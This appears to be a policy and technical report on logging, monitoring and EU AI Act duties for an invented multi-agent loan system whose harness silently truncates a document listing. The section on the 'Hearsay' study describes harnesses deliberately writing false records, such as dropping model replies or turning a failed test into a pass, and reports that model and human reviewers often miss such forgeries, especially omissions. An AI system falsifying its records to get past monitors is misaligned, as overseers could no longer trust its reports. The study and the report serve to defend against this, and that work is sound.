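| Identifiers of the run, of each step and of its parent (the step that started it) | Puts the work of several agents in order |
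| Hash of the manifest | Shows which configuration produced the report |
| Length, record count and hash of each tool result, before and after the harness processes it | Reveals cuts |
| Each search query, the index version, and the identifier, version and rank of each passage | Separates a passage the search missed from one an agent ignored |
| Each compaction, with the summary and a hash of the text it replaced | Shows which rules and findings survived |
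| Each hand-off, with sender, receiver and document numbers | Identifies the last agent that had a document |
| Each limit reached, and the reason the run ended | Separates finished runs from interrupted ones |
| Each monitor's verdict and the number of items it examined | Separates a real pass from a check that examined nothing |
| Each human decision, with the person, the time and the documents opened | Shows what the person had seen |

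Parent identifiers show the order of steps more reliably than timestamps, because the clocks on different machines can disagree. It also helps to record some of the passages that a search ranked below its cutoff. If the log showed the court notice in twenty-seventh place, an investigator could see at once why a search that returned 20 passages missed it.

### Tracing document 73

Suppose a borrower stops paying 14 months after the lender approved the loan, and an employee then finds the court notice in the 90-document file. The system processed this file before the lender introduced its size limit and its final check of the court register. The relevant log entries, with invented values, might look like this:

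| Entry | Written by | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harness | Run 5512 starts; manifest matches the certified one |
| 2 | Document store | Sends a listing of 90 documents: 9,000 characters, hash a41f |
| 3 | Harness | Delivers 60 documents to the intake agent: 6,000 characters, hash 7c09; length limit reached |
| 4 | Harness | Intake agent passes on 58 documents and sets aside 2 duplicates |
| 5 | Search tool | Query "bankruptcy or insolvency" over 58 documents; returns 20 passages, none from document 73 |
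| 6 | Harness | Retrieval agent passes on 41 documents |
| 7 | Harness | Analysis agent passes on 9 documents |
| 8 | Monitors | Format check passes; 14 cited passages examined, all support their claims |
| 9 | Loan officer | Approves the loan after opening only the report |

The investigator works backwards from the report. Document 73 is not among the 9, 41 or 58 documents that the agents passed on. The search in entry 5 covered only those 58 documents, so a better query would not have found the notice. Entries 2 and 3 show that the notice was missed because the intake agent received only 60 of the 90 documents the store sent.

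Hashes let the investigator confirm this even though the log contains no document names. If the lender can still produce the original listing, its hash should be a41f. The investigator then hashes the first 6,000 characters. If the result is 7c09, the harness delivered exactly that text, which ends at document 60.

An ordinary log would begin with the 60 delivered documents, and the investigator might conclude that the applicant had uploaded the notice after the decision. Entry 2 prevents this mistake, but only because the document store wrote it. If the code that shortens the listing also reported its original length, one bug could corrupt both the listing and the reported length.

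### Tamper-evident logs

An employee responsible for the error might be tempted to change entry 3. A tamper-evident log makes such a change visible by storing a hash with each entry that also depends on the entry before it. If *e*ᵢ is the text of entry *i* and *H* is the hash function, the stored hash is

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ).

Changing "60" to "90" in entry 3 changes *h*₃, so the recorded *h*₄ is no longer correct. Someone with full access to the log could recompute all the later hashes, so the operator should regularly send the latest one to an outside party, such as a public timestamping service. The outside copy also reveals deletion of the last few entries, which leaves a shorter but valid chain.

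The chain protects an entry only after the software has written it. Dai and colleagues showed this by adding a hash chain to the programming harness aider and making it write false records. In 14 runs, aider left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain verified all 28 records. If the lender's harness falsely recorded that it had delivered 90 documents, the chain would preserve that record.

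### Who can check the harness's record

*Hearsay* is about whether someone who was not present at a run can check the record that the harness wrote. Dai and colleagues first had a language model examine 16 agent frameworks, and it found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three had an append-only log written by the framework, in one case with a checksum, and the other 13 had no such log. A second model from another vendor agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts.

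For the main experiment, five programming harnesses worked on 14 tasks, and three language models and a panel of people read the resulting records. The records were useful. With them, the models named the fault that the agent had worked on in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with at most 17% when they saw only the finished code. The readers were much worse at judging whether a record was true. For this test, the researchers removed, changed or invented one item in copies of 115 records:

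| Reader | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini found the most alterations largely because it flagged so many records. These rates apply to careful forgeries, since the researchers revised their method until a strong model could not pick out the altered copy when shown it beside the original. Omissions were especially hard to detect. When the researchers asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude and DeepSeek were no better than chance at telling records with a missing reply from unaltered ones.

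The proposed remedy is a second log, kept by a program that the harness does not control. It records every request to the model and every reply, along with every process started and file changed. A script then compares this log with the harness's own. Entries found only in the second log are omissions from the harness's log, and entries found only in the harness's log were invented or changed.

In the strictest test, the researchers fixed all the rules before the runs. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for invented items raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. By the formula used for the lender's certification, zero false alarms in 84 records is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.5%. The check for omissions flagged 15 of these records, but each was a real case of SWE-agent dropping calls.

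Setting up the rules takes work. In an earlier test, the rules raised alarms on 37 of 115 clean records when they had only the exemptions chosen in advance. Adding exemptions afterwards reduced this to one. The tasks were all programming tasks lasting at most seven minutes, so the lender would have to measure both rates on its own records.

This ledger would also miss the lender's truncated listing. Because the harness cuts the text before sending it, the harness's record and the log of model traffic both show 60 documents. Dai and colleagues built a similar case in which a harness changed a failed test result to a pass before the model or the record received it. The ledger exposed the change in all 11 runs where it occurred, but only because it had also logged the test program's exit code, which signals success or failure. An exit code would not reveal the lender's truncation, because the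 listing tool exits successfully before its output is cut. The lender therefore needs another recording point at the document store, which supplies entry 2.

An operator could also rewrite its own ledger. To guard against this, the researchers retrieved the model provider's stored copies of 708 calls, and all matched the ledger exactly. A lender that asks its provider not to store calls, for privacy reasons, loses this independent check.

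### Logging duties in the AI Act

Creditworthiness checks count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, as Nannini and colleagues explain, so the Act's logging duties will cover the lender's system when they begin to apply in December 2027. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text of the Act, sets them out in three articles:

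| Article | Applies to | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system's design | The system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over its lifetime |
| 19 | Providers | Keep the automatically generated logs that are under their control |
| 26(6) | Deployers | Keep the automatically generated logs that are under their control |

Articles 19 and 26(6) both require logs to be kept for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions subject to governance rules under EU financial services law must keep the logs as part of their documentation under that law. A lender that builds the system and puts it into service for its own use is both provider and deployer.

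Keeping logs for six months would not be enough for the lender, whose borrower defaulted after 14 months. The Act sets six months as a minimum, so a loan system's logs should arguably be kept for as long as a wrong decision can still come to light. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft European logging standard from May 2026, supports this reading. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the draft would require providers to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it.

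The duty to keep logs also covers only logs that the provider or deployer controls. A model company's internal logs are usually outside the lender's control, so the lender has to record the requests and replies itself. Under Article 21, an authority with a reasoned request can demand access to the logs that the provider controls.

### Whether Article 12 covers truncation and retrieval

Articles 19 and 26(6) only require operators to keep the logs the system generates. Whether the harness must log a truncation in the first place therefore depends on Article 12. That article requires that the system can record events relevant to identifying situations in which it may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, supporting post-market monitoring, and letting deployers monitor its operation. It does not mention truncation or retrieval.

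One argument against a duty to log retrieval is that the legislators specified search records where they wanted them, and did not do so for loans. The third paragraph of Article 12 lists minimum log contents for remote biometric identification, including the reference database searched and the input data that led to a match. Article 12 also requires only traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", which leaves the provider some discretion.

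The purposes of the article, however, favour recording cuts. The relevant risks are those to health, safety or fundamental rights. A cut that removes a payslip could cause the system to refuse an applicant wrongly, which is a stronger example than an approval that costs the lender money. The harness cannot distinguish between kinds of document, so it would have to record every cut to capture the harmful ones. The deployer's monitoring duty is another reason to keep records, because it depends on the provider's instructions for use. If these limit files to 40 documents, the deployer needs a record of file sizes to know whether it is following them.

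Article 12 probably requires a loan system to be able to record truncation and to record retrieval in enough detail to show which documents the search covered. The case that it also requires recording every passage and its rank is weaker. No authority has settled the point, and Nannini and colleagues found that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specific to agents by early 2026.

The CEN draft would strengthen the case for logging when content is truncated. Its definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur, which fits a document that should have reached the next agent but did not. It also describes traceability as the ability to reconstruct how the system was functioning in enough detail to verify that it stayed within its intended purpose.

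### The state of the logging standards

The planned international standard ISO/IEC 24970 will describe what AI systems in general should log. Its draft, *Artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC, 2025), has headings for events that trigger logging, including software errors, outlier inputs, inputs outside the intended domain and model drift. There is no heading for truncation or retrieval. A file of 90 documents might count as an outlier, but an entry about its size would not show that the harness had cut the listing.

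Neither standard is final. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that the CEN standard had entered public enquiry, when national bodies comment. The German standards body DIN still lists the ISO/IEC document as a final draft on its project page, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, even a published European standard gives providers a presumption of compliance with the Act only after the Commission has reviewed it and listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

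Many developers format their logs using OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common names for monitoring data. It records each operation as a span, an entry with a start, an end and a parent. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has the status "Development", so names can still change. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved these conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August.

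The conventions cover part of what the lender needs. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.38 added details of tool calls and version 1.40 added a span for retrieval. None of the changes it lists up to version 1.41 concerns truncation or compaction, so the lender would have to define those fields itself. The lender should also record the version of the conventions in its manifest, because field names can change between versions. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model provider, and a monitor that still searched for the old name would find nothing and might report no problems.

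### Full content or hashes

A log with the full text of every step makes reconstruction easiest, and storage is less of an obstacle if the log saves only the new text at each step. The harness resends the growing history at every step, so an analysis agent that reads 40 documents one at a time sends about 2.9 million tokens in total, although its final context holds only 130,000. At four bytes per token, full copies of these requests for 10,000 such files would take up about 114 gigabytes a month, while the new text alone would take up about 5 gigabytes. The ledger in *Hearsay* took up 2.78 times the size of the records it checked because two harnesses rewrote their whole record at every step and the researchers kept each version. Without that repetition, it would have needed 1.08 times the size of those records.

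Privacy and security are more serious objections. A full log is a second copy of every applicant's payslips, debts and court notices, and it is easy to search across thousands of people. But a lender that omits all text from its traces for this reason may have only times and token counts to work from after a failure.

Logging hashes instead of text reduces the amount of personal data in the log, but a hash can be checked only while the original text still exists elsewhere. The lender stores uploaded documents and lending rules anyway, so hashes are enough for those. Summaries, queries and hand-off messages have to be kept in full, because the agents write them during the run and no other copy exists.

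A plain hash also reveals short values to anyone who can guess them. A monthly income below 10,000 euros, in whole euros, has only 10,000 possible values, and a computer can hash them all in a fraction of a second. Mixing a secret key into the hash prevents this. If each loan file has its own key, the lender can delete the file and the key together, and the remaining hashes no longer reveal anything. The tamper-evident chain should contain only these keyed hashes, with the text in a separate store. The lender can then delete an applicant's text without breaking the chain when data protection law requires deletion.

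Sampling further reduces the amount of sensitive text kept. If the lender keeps the full content of a random 5% of runs, it can study how often a fault occurs, but when a particular loan goes wrong, there is only a 5% chance that the full content exists. Keeping every run that raised an alarm does not solve this, because an integrity failure usually raises none. The lender should therefore record the events and hashes for every run and sample only the bulky text it can do without.

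The lender should restrict access to the remaining text, for example by encrypting it, requiring two people to approve each opening of a file, and logging who opened it and why. Engineers looking for a truncation rarely need the applicant's name or income, since the counts, lengths and document numbers in the event log were enough to trace document 73.

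## Monitoring and reporting duties in law and guidance

The AI Act's logging articles make records available but do not require anyone to search them for failures. For high-risk systems, four other provisions cover that work: Articles 9 and 72 for the provider, Article 26(5) for the deployer, and Article 73 for serious incidents. A lender that builds its own loan system is both provider and deployer, so it must comply with all four. If it instead buys the system from a software company, the company is the provider and the lender is the deployer.

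### The provider's duties

The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on how the system performs throughout its life. The data must let the provider judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. The word "actively" matters for integrity failures because a provider that waits for complaints will rarely hear about a missing document.

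The company does not hold the loan files, so it depends on the lender for most of this data. Their contract should require the lender to send file sizes, control totals and monitor alerts, none of which needs to include an applicant's name.

Article 72 also requires the provider to analyse interactions with other AI systems "where relevant". The lender's four agents form one system, so the general monitoring duty already covers their hand-offs. The clause on other systems would matter if, for example, the credit agency began to answer queries through its own agent.

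The provider must base its monitoring on a written plan, which is part of the technical documentation. The article sets no frequencies or alarm thresholds and requires only that the monitoring be proportionate to the technology and its risks. For the loan system, the company might commit to comparing file sizes with the certified range every week, counting the documents that reach each agent, running the test queries after every index update, and injecting faults every quarter.

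The provider uses the results for risk management under Article 9, which must continue for as long as the system is in use. The provider has to identify foreseeable risks, evaluate any further risks that the monitoring data reveal, and take measures against them. If the weekly comparison showed that 5% of files had more than 40 documents, the company would have to find out what happens to those files and respond, for example by sending them to a loan officer.

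Like the logging duties, Article 9 concerns health, safety and fundamental rights, so an overlooked payslip matters more here than an overlooked bankruptcy. Control totals catch both omissions, but the court register query catches only the bankruptcy, so a plan built around that query would leave out the people the Act protects.

### The deployer's duties

Under Article 26(5), the lender must monitor the system based on the provider's instructions for use and pass relevant information to the provider. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authority without undue delay and suspend use. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, then any importer or distributor and the authority.

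If the instructions limit files to 40 documents, a lender that submits a file of 90 is violating them. If they give no limit, the lender is using the system correctly, but once it notices that the listing ends at document 60, it must alert the company and stop using the system. A company that omits its certified limits from the instructions therefore makes it harder for customers to notice when they have exceeded those limits.

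If EU financial services law already regulates a financial institution's internal governance, complying with that law counts as fulfilling the monitoring duty in Article 26(5). The wording mentions only monitoring, so the duty to report incidents probably remains. A regulated lender that built its own system could also include its Article 72 plan in its existing monitoring arrangements, if those arrangements give equivalent protection.

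### Reporting deadlines

The European Commission's *Article 73* gives different deadlines for different serious incidents:

| Incident | Latest report after the provider or deployer becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A widespread infringement is roughly a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several member states. A lender that uses the same faulty system in several countries could therefore face the shortest deadline.

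These deadlines are outer limits. Ordinarily, the provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It may send an incomplete report and complete it later. After reporting, it must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action.

The provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later search for the causes. If an engineer discovers the truncated listing, the company should save the old harness, its settings and the trace, and send the report, before anyone raises the length limit and reruns the file. Meanwhile, the lender can protect applicants by having loan officers read the large files, which leaves the system unchanged.

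The report goes to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred. Under the amendments reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the EU's AI Office receives it instead if one company or group supplies both the general-purpose model and the system built on it. That exception would not apply here, because the software company uses another company's model.

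### Whether a wrongful refusal is a serious incident

Suppose document 78 in an applicant's file is a bank's letter confirming that she has repaid a 15,000-euro loan. The harness cuts off the listing at document 60, so the analysis agent counts the old loan as a current debt, and the report recommends refusal. No component signals an error, and a loan officer follows the recommendation.

The definition, quoted in the European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on incident reporting, covers an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of several outcomes. It does not require an error message. Even if the harness worked exactly as programmed, the definition can still apply, because it covers incidents as well as malfunctions, and a loan system that assesses debts from two thirds of a file is failing at its task. The loan officer's involvement does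 not rule this out, because an indirect cause is enough.

The difficulty is showing that a refused personal loan led to an outcome that counts as a serious incident. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, an unofficial copy of the article with the definitions inserted, lists four such outcomes: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A refused loan would seldom cause either of the first two. It is also hard to describe as harm to property, although an applicant who lost a large deposit because of it would have a better argument.

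The remaining condition concerns fundamental rights. A wrong refusal meets it only if someone has also infringed a legal obligation, and EU law gives nobody a general right to a loan. Two obligations could plausibly have been infringed. Data protection law requires organisations to keep personal data accurate, and the report lists a debt that the applicant no longer has. Discrimination law may also apply if the omissions mainly affect one group.

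One objection to the data protection argument is that it would make even a misspelt address in a high-risk system a serious incident. However, the word "serious" appears in each of the definition's other three outcomes but not in the one for fundamental rights, which suggests that any infringement of an obligation protecting those rights is enough. An authority could still read a threshold into the term "serious incident" itself. A debt of 15,000 euros that leads to a refusal would pass a moderate threshold, but the outcome of a single case remains uncertain.

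The discrimination case can be stronger, even though the cause is only a length limit. An applicant who has moved from another country may have to submit a certified translation with each foreign document, so 35 documents become 70, and the listing drops ten of them. If this leads to more wrongful refusals of people from certain ethnic backgrounds, it may be indirect discrimination, and the lender could hardly argue that an accidental cut serves a legitimate aim.

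| Invented case | Serious incident? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor catches the omission and the loan officer approves the loan | Probably not | The omission led to no refusal |
| The lender refuses an applicant because of a debt she has repaid | Arguable | Whether one consequential inaccuracy is enough |
| The length limit leads to more refusals of applicants with translated documents | Probably | Whether the pattern breaches discrimination law |
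| The lender approves a loan despite a bankruptcy | Probably not | Whether the lender's loss is serious harm to property |

The third case would not show up in any single file. To find it, the lender has to compare omissions and refusals across many files, including by file length and by whether a file contains translations.

A lender regulated by EU financial law may have even more reason to look for infringements of fundamental rights. Under Article 73, providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU law must report only those infringements. If the lender builds its own system and meets that condition, its reporting duty under Article 73 depends entirely on the most uncertain part of the definition of a serious incident.

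The Article 73 deadline depends on awareness of the failure, which limits what the article can achieve against failures that go unnoticed. If the applicant accepts the refusal and nobody checks the file, the 15 days never start. If she complains on 3 March 2028 and an employee finds the letter and the cut that day, the report is due no later than 18 March. Incident reporting therefore depends on the monitoring duties, the only ones of the four that could reveal the failure without a complaint.

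### When the duties begin

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit checks, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Sources differ on whether the start dates for monitoring and incident reporting also moved. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* states that the article comes into force on 2 August 2026, but the Commission's timeline lists no duties for high-risk systems among the rules enforceable since that date.

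The amended Article 113 of the EU AI Act postpones only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 9 and 26. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, so they follow the Act's general date of 2 August 2026, which the Omnibus left in place, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). But both articles apply only to high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in the postponed Section 1. Until Article 6 applies, no system is classified as high-risk, so the monitoring and reporting duties in Articles 72 and 73 have no practical effect.

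The Commission described this effect to member states in December 2025, in slides that the Council circulated as *Omnibus VII* (Council of the EU, 2025). According to the slides, duties outside the three sections may already apply but "do not yet have practical effect". The slides concerned the original proposal, which tied the start of the rules to the availability of standards. The final regulation sets fixed dates instead, but it postpones the same three sections, so the reasoning still holds.

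| Provision | Formal start for a loan system | Practical start for a loan system |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9, risk management | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26(5), monitoring by the deployer | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 72, post-market monitoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 73, incident reports | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |

The rules may not apply to the invented lender even after these dates, because its system is already in service. The amended Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems that were in service before the postponed rules begin to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption includes the logging duties. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), it also covers later units of the same type and model as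 long as the design stays the same.

For loan systems, the cut-off for the exemption is 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* still gives 2 August 2026, but the regulation prevails over an explanatory web page. One significant redesign can end a lender's exemption, and the lender would then need a working monitoring system immediately.

### Missing standards and guidance

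Harmonised standards are written by European standards bodies at the Commission's request, and following them gives a presumption of compliance once they are listed. The Commission requested them for the high-risk requirements in 2023 and 2025, and the rules were postponed partly because the standards were late.

One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. It is relevant because the Act requires a provider's quality management system to include post-market monitoring and incident-reporting procedures. It cannot replace technical checks, since a company can have a well-documented procedure for reviewing alerts and still have no monitor that counts documents. The European logging standard was still a draft in mid-2026.

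The Commission stresses in its slides that harmonised standards are voluntary, and it promises interim guidelines if the standards are late. It must also publish guidance on the monitoring plan, with a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules apply to loan systems. The Act originally provided for a mandatory template. According to the recitals, the Omnibus made it voluntary so that providers can adapt their monitoring to their own organisation.

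Three months is not enough for the software company to set up monitoring from scratch, because it would have to add record counts at each hand-off, collect baselines for files of different sizes and test its monitors with injected faults. It can do all of this before the template appears and rearrange the paperwork later.

Guidance on reporting incidents has also been slow. The Act set a deadline of 2 August 2025 for this guidance, but the Commission opened a consultation on a draft and a reporting template only on 26 September (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025). The draft does not cover the separate duty of companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The lender's model supplier may have that duty, but it would not know that the lender's harness had shortened a list.

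### Guidance outside the EU

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to release agents gradually and to keep monitoring them afterwards. The lender, for example, could have accepted files of up to 60 documents for a month before accepting files of up to 70. Document counts at each hand-off would then have revealed the length limit while it affected only files with 61 to 70 documents.

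In May 2026, Singapore also hosted an international meeting on AI safety, whose participants set out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The principles, which include auditability, runtime assurance and stability among several agents, are recommendations and create no duties for companies. The participants considered practice in multi-agent systems less mature than in some other areas, which is consistent with how few monitors for such systems have been tested.

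The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also voluntary. It recommends that organisations monitor a system's behaviour in production and have a plan for monitoring, incident response and change management after deployment. These recommendations are close to what Article 72 requires.

The Australian government commissioned the analysis *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), which sorts deployments by how much governance the agents share. At one end, a single organisation controls every agent. In the middle, several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules. At the other end, agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. The document makes no policy recommendations and does not commit the government to anything, so its status is weaker than that of the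 Singaporean and American frameworks.

Its classification is still useful to the lender. While the lender controls all four agents, it can add a check anywhere. If the credit agency replaced its database connection with an agent, the lender could count the records it received but could not inspect how that agent selected them. The lender would need an agreement with the agency to get the original count.

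### Whether agents need rules of their own

In an earlier version of its FAQ, the European Commission stated that the AI Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are "sufficient to cover AI agents", but called its thinking on agents preliminary. The loan system supports this view, because Article 72 applies to the truncated listing without mentioning agents, hand-offs or context windows. A rule written for today's harnesses might be obsolete before it took effect.

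The argument for explicit multi-agent rules is stronger where agents belong to different organisations. According to Reid and colleagues, failures can arise from interactions that no single organisation's controls can cover. Suppose the credit agency's agent returns the first 50 of 70 entries, as its designers intended, and the lender's system treats the list as complete. Each provider can show that its system followed its specification, and neither has the other's logs. Article 73 requires the provider of the loan system to investigate, but it cannot extend that investigation to the agency's agent.

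Article 25(4) of the Act partly addresses this problem. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a component or service for it to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. The software company could use such an agreement to require a total record count with every reply. However, the duty does not extend to suppliers of free and open-source tools. Two frameworks that Sehgal and colleagues found cutting tool results, langchain-core and smolagents, are open source. The duty also does not help when agents interact without a contract.

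For a system that one organisation controls, the main gap is therefore technical guidance on what to count and compare, which the Commission can supply without new legislation. The Act assigns duties to one provider at a time, so they are harder to apply to exchanges between independent agents. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

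Others object to the burden of the existing rules. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and describes the Omnibus as largely cosmetic because it gave more time without fixing the underlying problem. Even according to the Omnibus, compliance has been more burdensome than expected, because standards were late and national authorities were slow to be set up.

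With the invented figures for the lender, the checks would cost 38,560 euros a month to run, or less than 4 euros per file, which seems modest. This includes 5,000 euros for register queries, 9,560 for reading flagged files, 4,000 for reading a random sample, and 20,000 for reading the 500 files above the certified limit. Raposo's objection is stronger for the fixed costs of documentation and assessment, which a lender with 100 files a month would have to spread over far fewer loans. The Omnibus lets small and medium-sized companies submit simplified technical documentation, including the monitoring plan, but does not exempt them from monitoring.

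The delay also has critics. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* reports that civil society groups have urged EU leaders to support full enforcement (Uuk, 2026). In the 16 months between the original and new dates, the invented lender would handle 160,000 files. Its certification could not rule out a 1% failure rate, which would affect 1,600 of those files.

A sensible lender would monitor for some of these failures even without a legal duty, because each bad loan costs it 8,000 euros on average. It has much less reason to look for wrongful refusals, which cost it only the profit it would have made on the loan. The postponement therefore matters most to applicants the system wrongly turns down.

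## Deciding when to certify again

The lender's approval covers its system as it was on the day of the tests. Since then, its files have grown, its lending manual has changed, and its model provider may have altered the service. Repeating the whole approval after every such change would leave the system rarely running, but if the lender never repeated any part of it, the 300 clean files would gradually stop being good evidence about the system in use.

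### The EU rule

Article 3(23) of the AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, defines a substantial modification as a change to a system after its release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or modify the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it. Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment, even if the same organisation continues to use the system.

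For loan systems, Article 43(2) prescribes internal control, which involves no outside body. The company that made the change therefore decides whether it was substantial and, if so, also assesses the changed system. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that a customer who makes a substantial change becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

Under Article 43(4), if a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications. This exception does not cover the lender's models, because they do not learn from its files. The lender has little need for it, however, because the definition of a substantial modification already excludes changes that the provider foresaw. In one of Schnurr's examples, a vendor replaces the model inside a recruitment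 tool with a newer one that predicts noticeably differently. Whether this counts as a substantial modification depends on whether the first assessment allowed for it.

Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification but sets no date for them. The Commission was still preparing them in June 2026.

### Systems already in use

A different test applies to systems that are exempt because they were already in service. Article 111(2) ends their exemption only after "significant changes in their designs". A redesign can therefore end the exemption even if the lender foresaw it years earlier. Article 3(23) cannot be applied directly, because an exempt system may never have had a conformity assessment to compare it with.

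Under the article in the European Union's amending regulation, the exemption ends only after a "significant" change to the design. The recitals are not quite consistent on this point. One sentence preserves the exemption as long as the design "remains unchanged", and a later one ends it only after a significant change, but a recital cannot override an article. Raising the limit on the document listing from 6,000 to 12,000 characters would therefore probably leave the lender's exemption intact, while adding an agent that approves loans would probably end it. Growth in file sizes would not end the exemption, because it doesn't change the design.

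This gives the lender an incentive to avoid a thorough redesign. Repairing a length limit would not bring the whole Act into force for its system, but a redesign that removed the underlying weakness would. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030, whether or not they are redesigned.

### Foreseen behaviour, learning and drift

Agents behave differently from run to run, so a provider has to know which differences count as a change. Nannini and colleagues treat choosing tools from a documented list, adapting within a session and retrieving documents as normal operation, provided that these were foreseen, tested and documented in the first assessment and their risks were evaluated. They say that if the system updates its model's weights from live data and the assessment did not cover this, the resulting change may be a substantial modification.

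The hardest case is drift, in which the system's behaviour moves away from what the provider assessed without anyone deciding to change it. An agent might find new ways to combine its tools, or accumulate memories that gradually alter its decisions. If the provider cannot detect and describe this drift, it cannot tell whether the system is still the one it assessed. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk system with untraceable drift cannot lawfully go on the EU market, because its provider cannot show that it meets the requirements on logging, human oversight, accuracy and monitoring.

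Nannini and colleagues called this the current legal position in April 2026. The EU postponed those requirements three months later, so for a loan system the argument concerns a future duty. It is strongest on logging and monitoring, where a provider plainly falls short if it cannot trace what its system did. It is harder to apply to accuracy, because they themselves say that nobody has published adequate methods for evaluating drift in multi-agent systems. Read strictly, their conclusion would exclude from high-risk uses almost any multi-agent system that can drift.

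The lender can limit the sources of drift by giving its agents no memory between files and only a fixed list of tools. Drift can then come only from the model service, the document collections or the files themselves, all of which the lender already records. For systems with memory, Nannini and colleagues recommend saving versions of the tool list, memory and rules at set intervals, comparing behaviour with the assessed baseline, and starting a review automatically when the difference passes a threshold. The provider also needs a written procedure for deciding whether a difference counts as a substantial modification.

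### Ninety documents and no new component

The lender tested retrieval on files of up to 40 documents, and retrieval counts as foreseen behaviour only within that range. If files grow to 90 documents while every prompt, model and setting stays the same, it is unclear whether this counts as modifying the system.

The wording of Article 3(23) suggests not. It requires "a change to an AI system", and the Act defines input data separately, as data that a system receives. Applicants who upload more documents change the input. If that counted as a modification, people outside the provider's control could oblige it to repeat its assessment, and nobody could say which day the modification happened. Nannini and colleagues describe the same difficulty with the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules. Its test for modified software assumes separate updates and fits gradual change badly.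 Also, the harness already cut off the listing at document 60 on the day of the approval, so the first assessment was incomplete from the start and has not become outdated.

The argument that this counts as a modification starts from the second half of the definition, which covers changes to the intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines that purpose to include the "specific context and conditions of use" that the provider states in its instructions, sales material or technical documentation. If the figure in these documents is 40, a file of 90 falls outside the conditions that the provider assessed. Schnurr's summary of the Blue Guide supports the same conclusion, since it treats a change as substantial if the change takes the product outside the original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the risk, and requires new protective measures.

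This argument is weaker when a customer ignores the instructions, because the provider sets the intended purpose and the customer's use does not change it. The Act calls such use "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which providers must consider in their risk management. The argument is much stronger once the provider rewrites its instructions to allow 90 documents, even though editing a manual changes no software. If only software changes counted, a company could assess a system for small files and offer it for files of any size the next day, and the words about intended purpose would have little effect.

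Growth in file sizes alone is therefore probably not a substantial modification, but a provider's decision to accept larger files probably is, unless the first assessment planned for it. Neither answer is certain, and Schnurr lists wider use within one high-risk category among the points that need guidance. He discusses a close parallel, in which a company extends a recruitment tool from entry-level jobs to all its vacancies without adding data or functions.

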